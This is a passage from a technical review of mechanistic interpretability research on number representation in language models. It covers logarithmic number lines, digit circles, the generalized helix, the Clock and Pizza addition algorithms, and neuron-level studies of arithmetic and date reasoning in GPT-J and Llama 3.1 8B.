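| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.33 | 1.93 |

With PCA, the spacing of numbers in every model is close to logarithmic or even more compressed. The PLS values are higher because PLS pulls the layout towards the even spacing of its target. The PLS value for Mistral-7B is also very uncertain (14.87 ± 8.28). The PCA value for Llama-3.1-8B is hard to interpret because the line kept the numbers only loosely in order (a rank correlation of 0.41, compared with over 0.9 for the other five models).

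Some of the compression may come from the length of the written number. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with strings of random letters matched in length to the numbers. In Pythia-2.8B the letters gave a rank correlation of 0.89 and β = 0.53, close to the numbers' 0.94 and 0.54, but the line explained only about half as much of the variation for letters (16%) as for numbers (31%). A number's length grows roughly with its logarithm, gaining one digit each time the number is multiplied by ten, so a model that tracked only length would seem to have a logarithmic number line.

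Cacioli (2026), an independent researcher, tried to separate the two in the preprint *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*. The study placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in short sentences and measured the distance between the activations for every pair. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at the layers with the best fit, differences in log n accounted for 83% to 88% of the variation in these distances, and differences in n for 14% to 32%. The logarithm also fitted better at every layer examined in Mistral-7B. When log n and the number of digits were compared as explanations for the distances, log n accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation and the number of digits for 8% to 15%.

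Cacioli suggests that the training text causes the compression. In six million whole numbers from web pages, frequency fell with size roughly as n^(−0.77). A system that gives more of its limited precision to frequent numbers will spread small numbers out and crowd large ones together. The study did not alter the text to see whether the spacing changed, so this evidence is correlational.

The choice of numbers makes the study a weaker test for circular codes. Of the 17 numbers above 9, all except 15 end in 0, so the last digit hardly varies. Cacioli planned to search for repeating patterns only if the smooth curves fitted badly, and they never did. Cacioli also writes that Zhu and colleagues found an evenly spaced target fitted better than a logarithmic one, but that team only predicted logarithms.

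Shifting activations had little effect on answers in the layers where the logarithmic pattern was clearest. Cacioli asked Llama which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight", and shifted the activations along the direction for size. At layer 5 this changed the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random direction. Later layers might use information about size in a way that a shift along one direction doesn't disturb.

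### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. If the model represented numbers on a line, noise would usually cause small errors instead, such as 831 or 834 for 833.

They also asked the model to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the numbers differed in the units, 97% in the tens and 92% in the hundreds. Closeness in value evidently made little difference, whereas if the model placed numbers on a line, 121 and 122 would be much harder to tell apart than 121 and 921.

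Errors can come from the calculation as well as from how the model encodes its inputs, so Levy and Geva also probed the activations. In base 10, their probes place digit d at an angle of 36 × d degrees on its circle, so for 17 the units probe should return 252 degrees and the tens probe 36 degrees. The probes were most accurate in base 10, at over 90%, followed by base 5, at 67% in Llama 3 8B and 72% in Mistral-7B.

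A single circle with 2,000 places, one for each number, worked less than 1% of the time. Neighbouring numbers on such a circle are only 0.18 degrees apart. Levy and Geva argue that representing each digit separately protects a number from small errors. A 1% error turns 120 into 121 on a line, but it is too small to move any digit of 120 to the next digit on that digit's circle.

Levy and Geva got exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases when they moved a digit around its circle, but in fewer than 1% when they moved the number along a line. The circles therefore influence the output more than the line does, but most interventions on them still failed to produce the intended number. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may hold several redundant codes at once, or that information may leave the number's token before the layer where they intervened.

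### Waves of any period

The sinusoidal probe that Kadlčík and colleagues introduced does not assume digits or particular periods. Štefánik and colleagues simplified it so that each of 100 waves has its own learned frequency, phase and amplitude. For every candidate number r from 0 to 999, the probe calculates

score(r) = Σ a(j) × z(j) × sin(f(j) × r + φ(j))

and chooses the candidate with the highest score. Here z(j) is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, a(j), f(j) and φ(j) are the amplitude, frequency and phase of wave j, and the sum runs over all the waves. Suppose that the activation holds 17 as the heights of these waves at 17. For r = 17, every product in the sum is then positive and the score is high, while for most other candidates positive and negative products partly cancel.

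Štefánik and colleagues tested the probe on six models, with numbers in ordinary sentences about topics such as medicine and cooking. For most layers and models it identified over 90% of numbers absent from its training set, and most of the poor results came from the first and last layers. A probe trained on one of the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B also worked well on the others, so the representation changes little between them. Probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on synthetic arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on those prompts worked badly on ordinary sentences. Many other studies in this field use only arithmetic prompts, so their results should be treated with caution.

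They also took calculations that the models had got wrong and moved the activations towards the pattern for the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division, which shows that later layers can use a number represented in this form. It isn't a way of repairing arithmetic, because the researchers supplied the right answer and picked the best intervention strength for each layer.

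The sinusoidal description is the least specific of the five, because a wave with a period of many thousands is almost a straight line between 0 and 999, and a sum of enough waves can approximate most smooth curves. The probe's success shows that activations hold a number's exact value in a recoverable form, which the linear probes of Zhu and colleagues had failed to find. It does not show which waves the model uses, or whether the representation also includes a line.

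### The generalized helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a code with few enough parts to test one by one. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J's activations after its first layer. They also found that, for numbers from 0 to 99, the direction of greatest variation was nearly a straight line in n. A circle combined with steady movement along a line is a helix, like the thread of a screw. The generalized helix has several circles that share a single line:

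helix(n) = C × B(n)

B(n) = [n, cos(2πn/2), sin(2πn/2), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5), cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/100), sin(2πn/100)]

The nine entries of B(n) are the basis functions, which depend only on n. C is a matrix with nine columns, each a direction in the residual stream. In the formula, the activation for n is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its basis function. Only C differs between models and layers.

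On a circle of period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360 × n/T degrees, minus any full turns. For n = 17 and T = 10, this is 612 degrees, which is one full turn plus 252 degrees. The table gives the other angles, with 18 for comparison.

| Period T | Angle of 17 | Cosine and sine for 17 | Angle of 18 | Gap between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | −1, 0 | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 144° | −0.81, 0.59 | 216° | 72° |
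| 10 | 252° | −0.31, −0.95 | 288° | 36° |
| 100 | 61.2° | 0.48, 0.88 | 64.8° | 3.6° |

The circle of period 100 alone could in principle identify every number from 0 to 99, but an error of 1.8 degrees puts 17 halfway to 18. The circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 reduce this risk of confusion because consecutive numbers are at least 36 degrees apart on them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the circles in GPT-J are generally larger when their period is longer. Points 3.6 degrees apart are farther from each other on a larger circle, which offsets some of the fragility.

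The researchers chose the periods partly by judgement. The peak at period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not when they analysed 361, probably because an odd count leaves no measured frequency at exactly 1/2. They chose 100 partly because its component was large and partly because people write numbers in base ten. The case for all four periods therefore depends on the interventions.

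### Testing the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to the activations at the first number's token in sums such as "36+59=", with numbers from 0 to 99. At each layer they followed these steps:

1. Use PCA to reduce each activation to 100 dimensions.
2. Find the coefficients that best predict the reduced activations from the basis functions, by linear regression.
3. Convert the coefficients back to the full residual stream, which gives C.

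They then patched the helix's reconstruction into runs on sums with a different first number and measured the average rise in the logit of the original answer.

They compared the helix with four alternatives. The original activation shows the most a reconstruction could be expected to restore. The PCA baseline keeps the nine directions along which the activations vary most, whatever they mean. The circle baseline is the helix without its line, and the polynomial baseline replaces the circles with powers of n up to the ninth. The table shows the rise at the best layer of GPT-J for addition and five other tasks.

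| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial | Original activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| a mod 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

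For addition, the helix restores 86% of the effect of the original activation, compared with 73% for PCA and 37% for the polynomial. Removing the line reduces the helix's effect only slightly, so the circles account for most of the effect in this range. Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. In Pythia-6.9B, the best helix with one circle used period 100, the best with two used periods 10 and 100, and the best with three used periods 5, 10 and 100.

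PCA outperforms the helix in division, multiplication and the equation, so the nine directions of greatest variation hold something useful that the helix leaves out. Division is the hardest case for the helix, since a plain polynomial does as well there. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J uses the helix for addition and may have further structure for other tasks.

The results for a mod 2 are close together and hard to interpret. The helix scores slightly higher than the original activation, perhaps because the reconstruction leaves out information that interferes with the answer, or because the average over 100 pairs is noisy. The polynomial reaches 0.88, even though no weighted sum of nine powers of n can follow all 99 switches between even and odd. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a reconstruction supplies the remainder.

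Kantamneni and Tegmark also checked whether nine basis functions were flexible enough to fit almost any set of 100 points. They shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that the helix for 17 might be trained on the activation for 62. The shuffled helix had no meaningful effect on the answer. They then fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in reconstructions for the other 20%, which did better than PCA.

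The researchers also fitted a helix with a single period of 100 to numbers that did not end in 3, then projected the numbers that did, such as 3, 13 and 23, into the same space. These numbers fell roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95, which suggests a continuous curve rather than a separate position for each number. In GPT-J, removing the helix's directions from the activation hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation, so the model needs those directions as well as being able to use them.

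All of these tests stop at 99. When Kantamneni and Tegmark included numbers up to 360, their positions along the direction of greatest variation in GPT-J no longer followed one line and jumped sharply at 100. They concluded that the model represents three-digit numbers in a different space. GPT-J has a single token for each of these numbers, so the jump cannot come from the number of tokens. The model must have learned the difference between two-digit and three-digit numbers from text.

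### A count that the text never states

In all of these studies the number appears in the prompt, so the model's representation of it might depend on how people write numbers. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examined a number that Claude 3.5 Haiku has to compute, the count of characters in the current line. To continue a text with lines of fixed width, a model has to know when to start a new line, but the text doesn't state the character count, and tokens vary in length.

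Gurnee and colleagues found that the model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running count on a low-dimensional curve. Individual features are each active over one stretch of the curve. The researchers compare them to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Attention heads then twist the curve as one step toward the model's decision to break the line.

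T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the experiment with open models on 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. In Llama 3.1 8B, three dimensions held 97% of the variation in the average activation for each character count. These averages traced a helix that turned about once every 155 characters, and Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B had almost the same period. GPT-2's curve was much less regular, and GPT-2 models predicted at most 20% of the line breaks correctly, compared with 78% for Gemma-2-9B.

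Unlike the helix for written numbers, this one has a period close to the width of the line and unrelated to base ten. Any smooth curve that bends round once over the range of possible counts would give a similar period, and T-Tech tested only one width.

It is also unclear how much the line-breaking decision depends on the helix. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes training a model further to bring its representations of character counts closer to an ideal helix. Transplanting the resulting helix into the original model reduced the line-breaking error only from 13.5 to 12.9, so most of the error must come from outside the transplanted directions.

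### How far the descriptions agree

Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits are a generalized helix with periods 10, 100 and so on. The circle of period 10 represents the units digit exactly. The tens digit depends on n mod 100, but Levy and Geva's circle for that digit differs slightly from the circle of period 100. Their circle puts every number from 10 to 19 at 36 degrees, while on the circle of period 100 the angle increases steadily from 36 degrees for 10 to 68.4 degrees for 19.

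Digit probes could succeed on a model that has only a smooth circle of period 100 and no separate code for digits. If a probe turns the circle back by 16.2 degrees, every number lies within 16.2 degrees of the mark for its tens digit. The marks are 36 degrees apart, so the nearest one is always correct. For example, 17 moves from 61.2 to 45 degrees, and the nearest mark is at 36, the mark for tens digit 1. The two codes do predict different errors. On the smooth circle, 19 and 20 are almost together, so noise would affect the tens digit mostly in numbers ending in 9 or 0.

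The sinusoidal code includes the circles of the helix as a special case, and its slowest waves can replace the line. Models could share this code without all having the same usable helix, since Fu and colleagues found periodic peaks in every model but could read remainders from only some.

The logarithmic line is harder to reconcile with the helix. A helix spaces numbers evenly, so 5 is as far from 10 as 85 is from 90, while on a logarithmic line the first distance is twelve times the second. In GPT-J, the distance between two activations grows more slowly than the difference between the numbers they represent. Either shape could explain this, because the straight-line distance between two points on a circle also grows more slowly than the arc between them.

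The patching results support circles for sums below 100. A ninth-degree polynomial, which can follow a logarithm fairly closely over most of that range, restored little of the answer. The evidence for compression comes mainly from numbers spread over several powers of ten, and none of these studies fitted a helix to such numbers. A model could use circles to place a number among its neighbours and a compressed line to tell hundreds from thousands. For three-digit numbers, the helix would also need a circle of period 1,000 to cover the hundreds digit that Levy and Geva's probes recovered, and Kantamneni and Tegmark did not include one.

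## Adding by rotating around circles

To answer "36+59=", a model has to turn the helices of 36 and 59 into the helix of 95. Adding the two activations entry by entry works for the helix's line but not for its circles. On the circle of period 10, 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. Adding the two points gives a point in the direction of 270 degrees, but 95 belongs at 180 degrees. The Clock algorithm adds the angles instead, which requires multiplication.

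### The Clock algorithm

For a circle of period T, let w = 360°/T, so that the number n sits at the angle w × n. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Represent a and b as the points (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Calculate the point for a + b with two trigonometric identities:
 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)
 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)
3. Give every candidate answer c the score
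 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) × cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) × sin(wc)
 and add up the scores from all the circles.

The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c and a + b are at the same place on the circle. Step 3 is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed weights for each candidate c. Step 2 is hard because it multiplies two values that both depend on the input.

The table works through 36 + 59 on the four circles of the generalized helix.

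| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum, without full turns | What it shows about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It ends in 95, since 342/3.6 = 95 |

If all four circles count equally, the candidates score as follows.

| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
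|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 or 100 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The short periods easily rule out 94 and 96. The closest competing answers are 85 and 105, so when a model that adds this way makes a mistake, it should often be off by exactly ten. The circles cannot separate 95 from 195, because 100 is a multiple of every period. To tell them apart, the model needs the line or some other information about size.

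### Clocks and pizzas in small networks

Researchers first found this procedure in a network far smaller than a language model. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

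The embeddings of the finished network contained waves at only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of them. The numbers from 0 to 112 go around these five circles 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. The network computed its answer from ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each circle. The value that step 2 predicts explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in each direction.

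Nanda and colleagues confirmed with ablations that the network depended on these ten directions. When they kept only them, the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell by half. When they removed only these directions, the loss rose from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

They called the procedure Fourier multiplication. The name "Clock" comes from *The Clock and the Pizza*, in which Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a network can't easily multiply. A standard transformer can, because an attention head scales the content it copies by a weight that also depends on the input. Zhong and colleagues trained two networks to add modulo 59, one with these weights fixed at a constant value and one with them free to vary. Both learned to place the numbers on circles, but they used the circles differently.

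The network with constant attention used what Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza algorithm. It starts with the average of the two points, which needs no multiplication:

average = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The average of the two numbers' points lies inside the circle, either at half the angle of their sum or directly opposite. In both cases, doubling its angle gives the angle of the sum. For 36 + 59 on the circle of period 10, the average is at 270 degrees, and twice 270 is 540, or 180 after one full turn.

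The method fails when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because the factor in front, cos(w(a−b)/2), is then zero and the average is at the centre, where it has no direction. On the circle of period 10, this happens for both 36 + 51 and 37 + 52, so the average can't distinguish a sum ending in 7 from one ending in 9. A network can recover by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

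The two algorithms therefore predict different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. This network answered 32.8% of sums correctly with its best single circle and 91.4% with three circles. The network with ordinary attention answered 100% correctly with three.

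Another test measured how moving each input point slightly changes the score. In the Pizza algorithm, the output depends only on the average of the two points, so moving either one has the same effect. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of moving one point depends on the position of the other. The effects of moving the two points were 99% similar in the constant-attention network and 33% similar in the ordinary one.

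Both networks had circles in their embeddings, so finding circles there doesn't show which algorithm a model uses to add. Small changes to a network's width or attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

Zhong and colleagues did not explain how the MLP doubles the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that it does so by numerical integration, which approximates an integral with a sum of many small pieces. The following idealised version shows why this works. Suppose each neuron has a preferred direction φ, gives cos(θ−φ) for an input at angle θ (or zero if the cosine is negative), and adds to the output in the direction 2φ. With neurons spread evenly round the circle, the sum of their outputs approximates the integral

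∫ max(0, cos(θ−φ)) × cos(2φ) dφ = (2/3) × cos(2θ)

and the same holds for the sine. Twelve neurons at intervals of 30 degrees, given an input at 270 degrees, produce an output at exactly 180 degrees. No neuron multiplies anything by a second input.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks with apparently different circuits implement the same algorithm at a more abstract level. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the Clock to multiplication modulo a prime. Every nonzero remainder is a power of one fixed number, so a network can multiply two nonzero remainders by adding their exponents on a circle.

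### How GPT-J adds

These small networks learned only addition with remainders, whereas a language model learns from general text, and the answers to its sums don't wrap round at 113 or any other number. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that GPT-J represents the numbers from 0 to 99 on a generalized helix, then looked for the Clock algorithm in the model.

They first examined the activation at the final token, where the model produces the answer. At some layers, a helix for the sum alone, with nine basis functions, fitted this activation better than the 27 directions of greatest variation did. They then patched individual parts of the model. The total effect of a part is the change in the answer's logit when they patch its output. The direct effect is the change when they patch only the direct route from that part to the logits, so that later parts cannot respond. A part with a large total effect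 and a small direct effect affects the answer mostly through later parts.

| Layers | Main components | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 14 | Attention heads | Copy the helices of a and b to the final token |
| 14 to 18 | MLPs, with a few attention heads | Build the helix of a + b |
| 19 to 27 | MLPs, with a few attention heads | Turn the helix of a + b into scores for the answers |

GPT-J has 448 attention heads. Patching the 20 most influential ones restored 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark classified 11 of the 20 as carrying a and b. Nine are in layers 9 to 14 and the other two in layers 16 and 18. Five more, mostly in layers 24 to 26, take the helix of the sum from earlier MLPs and pass it to the output. The remaining four, in layers 15 to 18, handle the helices of a, b and the sum, and could help build the sum. To check the classification, the researchers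 replaced each head's output with only the helices that matched its role, and recovered almost 80% of the effect of the 20 heads' real outputs.

MLPs matter more than attention heads. Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs (layers 14 to 27 except 15, 24 and 25) achieved 95% of the effect of patching all of them. From layer 14 to layer 18, a helix of a + b fits the MLP outputs increasingly well, and most of their effect goes through later components. From layer 19 on, the fit is worse and the direct effect on the answer is larger.

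GPT-J has more than 440,000 neurons in the layers the researchers considered, too many to patch one at a time, so they estimated each neuron's effect from gradients. They kept the 4,587 most influential neurons, about 1% of the total, and set the rest to their average values. The model still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. They then modelled each neuron's input, the weighted sum it takes before applying its curve, as

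N(a, b) = Σ over t of [ c(t) × t + Σ over T of c(T, t) × cos(2π(t − d(T, t))/T) ]

Here t takes the values a, b and a + b, T takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100, and c and d are fitted separately for each neuron. When these modelled inputs replaced the real ones, the model performed about 75% as well. The terms that contributed most were mainly those for a and b in layers 14 to 18 and those for a + b from layer 19 on, which is consistent with the different roles of the MLPs.

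GPT-J's errors also fit this picture. Its wrong numerical answers were ten too low 45.7% of the time and ten too high 27.9% of the time. Forgetting to carry does not seem to explain the low answers, since errors of minus ten were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark point instead to the final stage, where the model's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, as in the example of 85 and 105 above, and also slope slightly towards smaller numbers. They found that neurons whose effect on the scores repeats every 200 numbers were common, and the model may use these to tell 95 from 195.

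They also tested why a model might use circles. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 99, and the fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.997). They then added pairs of numbers by adding their positions on the line, and counted a sum as correct if the result fell closest to the position of the right answer. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Small deviations from the line are enough to move a sum closer to a wrong number.

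### The missing multiplication

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate step 2 of the Clock algorithm in GPT-J. They showed that layers 14 to 18 take in the helices of a and b and produce the helix of a + b, and they suppose that the model uses the trigonometric identities to do this. But a Pizza-style procedure would also turn circles for a and b into circles for a + b, so their patching experiments do not distinguish between the two methods. They acknowledge that GPT-J might combine several methods.

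The multiplication would be hard to find in any case. A GPT-J neuron applies a nonlinear function to one weighted sum, which can multiply the inputs implicitly. For instance, squaring x + y produces the term 2xy. Thousands of neurons with slightly different weights could together supply the needed products without any one of them computing a recognisable part of the identity.

Llama 3.1 8B has a different kind of MLP. Each neuron takes two weighted sums of the activation, using "gate" weights for one and "up" weights for the other, then applies a nonlinear function to the gate sum and multiplies the result by the up sum. This design makes it easy to compute products of inputs. It may also explain why the helix of a + b had a weaker effect in Llama than in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, even though Llama's representations of individual numbers fitted a helix well. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama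 probably uses a modified algorithm, which they left for others to investigate.

### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B for sums of numbers from 1 to 100 and for dates and times, such as "What month is six months after August?" Answering the date and time questions requires addition with remainders. August is month 8, 8 + 6 = 14, and 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2, which is February.

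A model might do this by moving along a circle of twelve months. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found such circles for weekdays and months (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2025), and co-occurrence in text gives a reason to expect them. Feucht and colleagues confirmed that Llama has a circle for the weekday or month at the token where the prompt names it. The question was whether the model adds by moving along that circle.

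Llama's accuracy suggests that it doesn't add by rotating around a circle. Rotating four months from November is no harder than rotating four months from January. But Llama answered every months question correctly when the sum was at most 12, as in "three months after June", and only 55% when the sum was larger. Hours showed the same pattern, with 100% and 60.6%.

To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This method trains a small set of directions and patches only those, not the whole activation. For example, a researcher takes "six months after October" and "two months after April" and looks for directions that hold the starting month. If the search succeeds, copying the activation's values along these directions from the first prompt to the second changes the starting month from April to October, and the model answers December. The researchers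 trained the directions on 3,584 pairs of prompts for each task and tested them on 512 others, using only prompts that Llama answered correctly.

At the final token, just before the MLP in layer 18, eight of the 4,096 directions were enough to change the starting month as intended in 93.4% of test pairs, and another eight were enough to change the number of months in 97.5%. Just after this MLP, the starting month could no longer be changed cleanly, but eight directions were enough to change the answer with 85.2% success. Weekdays and hours gave similar results. For ordinary sums, the answer was just as easy to find after layer 18 (96.6%), but the two numbers were harder to separate before it (61.7% and 63.8%).

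The same layer could still perform different calculations for different questions. To test this, the researchers patched activations between tasks along the directions that represent the answers in both. They copied the activation from "6+8=" into questions about months, where a shared code for 14 should produce February. The intervention worked at least 40% of the time in all three tasks, and for months it worked about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention.

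The reverse experiment copies the activation from "six months after August" into an addition prompt. The output should be 14 if the model has calculated the full sum, and 2 or "February" if it has already taken the remainder. In over 60% of cases, the model wrote the full sum or that sum plus 100, and it never wrote a month. It also distinguished between sums that lead to the same month, such as 3 and 15. Even when Llama got a question wrong, as with "twenty months after October", the copied activation produced the correct sum, 30, in 63% of interventions. In these cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

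The extra 100 is consistent with the circles Feucht and colleagues found. The periods of these circles all divide 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same position on every one. Feucht and colleagues also suggest that the model never needs the hundreds digit for questions about dates and times.

The model has one circle for the weekday in the question and another for the weekday in the answer, but it adds using circles for ordinary numbers. At the final token, probes could not reliably detect a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the directions for the answer had appeared.

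### Twenty-eight neurons

To find those circles, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums to recover cos(2π(a+b)/T) and sin(2π(a+b)/T) from the final token's activation, for every period T from 1 to 150. The probes recovered periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 clearly. The signal for longer periods was strong but spread over a wide range, and the researchers kept 50 and 100 partly because numbers are written in base 10. They do not list 3, 7, 12 or 24 among the reliably recovered periods. By contrast, Fu and colleagues found that a probe can read n mod 3 almost perfectly from the number embeddings of Llama-3-8B, a closely related model. A remainder may therefore be readable from the embeddings without being prominent in the representation of a sum.

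The probes, trained only on sums, also revealed circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 in the activations for months, weekdays and hours. The researchers then looked for neurons in the MLP of layer 18 that write to the directions holding the answer. They scored each neuron by how much of its output direction lay within those directions, and chose a threshold of 0.4 after inspecting the distribution of scores. For addition, 28 neurons passed, about 0.2% of the layer. These 28 included all the neurons that passed for months (16) and weekdays (15), and all but one of the 26 that passed for hours.

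The table shows the model's accuracy when the researchers set some of the neurons in this MLP to zero. For the three cyclic tasks, it covers offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons active | The 28 neurons set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
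| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

Removing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on sums from about 95% to 24%, while removing all the MLP's other neurons cut it only to 86%. The rest of the model was intact in both cases, so the results measure how much this MLP's contribution depends on the 28 neurons, not whether those neurons can add on their own. Without them, the model still did much better than guessing, so other layers presumably supply some of the answer.

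The neurons form groups, one for each of the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron in the period 5 group has an activation that repeats every five numbers as the sum rises, and it writes to the circle of period 5. Each neuron in a group contributes an arrow whose length is set by its activation, and the arrows add up to one that points roughly at the right remainder. For "four hours after 18:00", the combined arrow from the period 10 group points towards 2, the last digit of 22, and other groups do the same on their own circles.

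The group for period 2 has two neurons. One is active when the model adds an even and an odd number, the other when it adds two even numbers, and they push the activation in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues set only these two neurons to zero in questions about months, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours with the wrong parity. These neurons therefore separate numbers that lie close together on the large circles, as the scores for 94 and 96 in the worked example suggest.

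The gated neurons may also answer the question left open for GPT-J. When the model adds hours, 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly one input through the gate and the other through the up weights. One neuron's gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its up weights respond when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron multiplies the two readings, which combines information from both inputs, as step 2 of the Clock algorithm requires.

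However, one such product is not enough for a rotation. It also contains an unwanted term for the difference, since cos x × cos y = ½cos(x+y) + ½cos(x−y), and other neurons would have to cancel that term. Feucht and colleagues do not show that the group implements the identities exactly. For ordinary sums, none of the 28 neurons separates the two numbers between its gate and up weights, because both sets of weights respond to both numbers.

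### Limits of the Llama evidence

The steering experiments are the weakest part of the study. Feucht and colleagues set the position on each circle to match a chosen sum and expected the model to give the corresponding month, day or hour. On average it did, even though the probes that defined the circles were trained only on addition. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and results varied between prompts. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" and largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason in its summary of the study, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

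The need for such strong amplification suggests that the model also carries the sum somewhere other than on these circles at layer 18. The ablations and the patching between tasks used no amplification, so they still show that the model uses the 28 neurons and that sums and dates share a code, though not that the circles are the whole of that code.

The set of 28 neurons is probably incomplete as well. With only these neurons active in the MLP, most of the added errors came from sums of two large numbers. Neurons with long periods would help most with such sums, and the threshold of 0.4 may have excluded some of those neurons.

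Weekdays also fit the account less well than months. Patching from weekdays to addition gave sums that were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1, while the steering experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an agreed numbering for weekdays and say they do not understand the model's numbering. The ablations still show that the neurons matter for weekdays.

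Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they warn that others may not use the same neurons or even the same method. GPT-J, for instance, builds the sum over several layers and has no gates. They did not analyse how Llama converts a sum such as 14 into February.

This conversion does not seem to be a general operation for taking remainders. For months, accuracy was 100% for sums up to 12, 68.1% for sums in the second cycle and 30.8% for sums in the third. Feucht and colleagues also asked Llama directly for remainders ("What is (a + b) mod k?"), with a and b up to 200 and k from 2 to 100. It did badly for most values of k, including 7, 12 and 24. Even when they restricted the sums to the range of the date and time questions, it did worse on explicit questions, such as (8 + 6) mod 12, than on questions about weekdays, months and hours, such as which month is six months after August.

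## One pathway for size, another for the last digit

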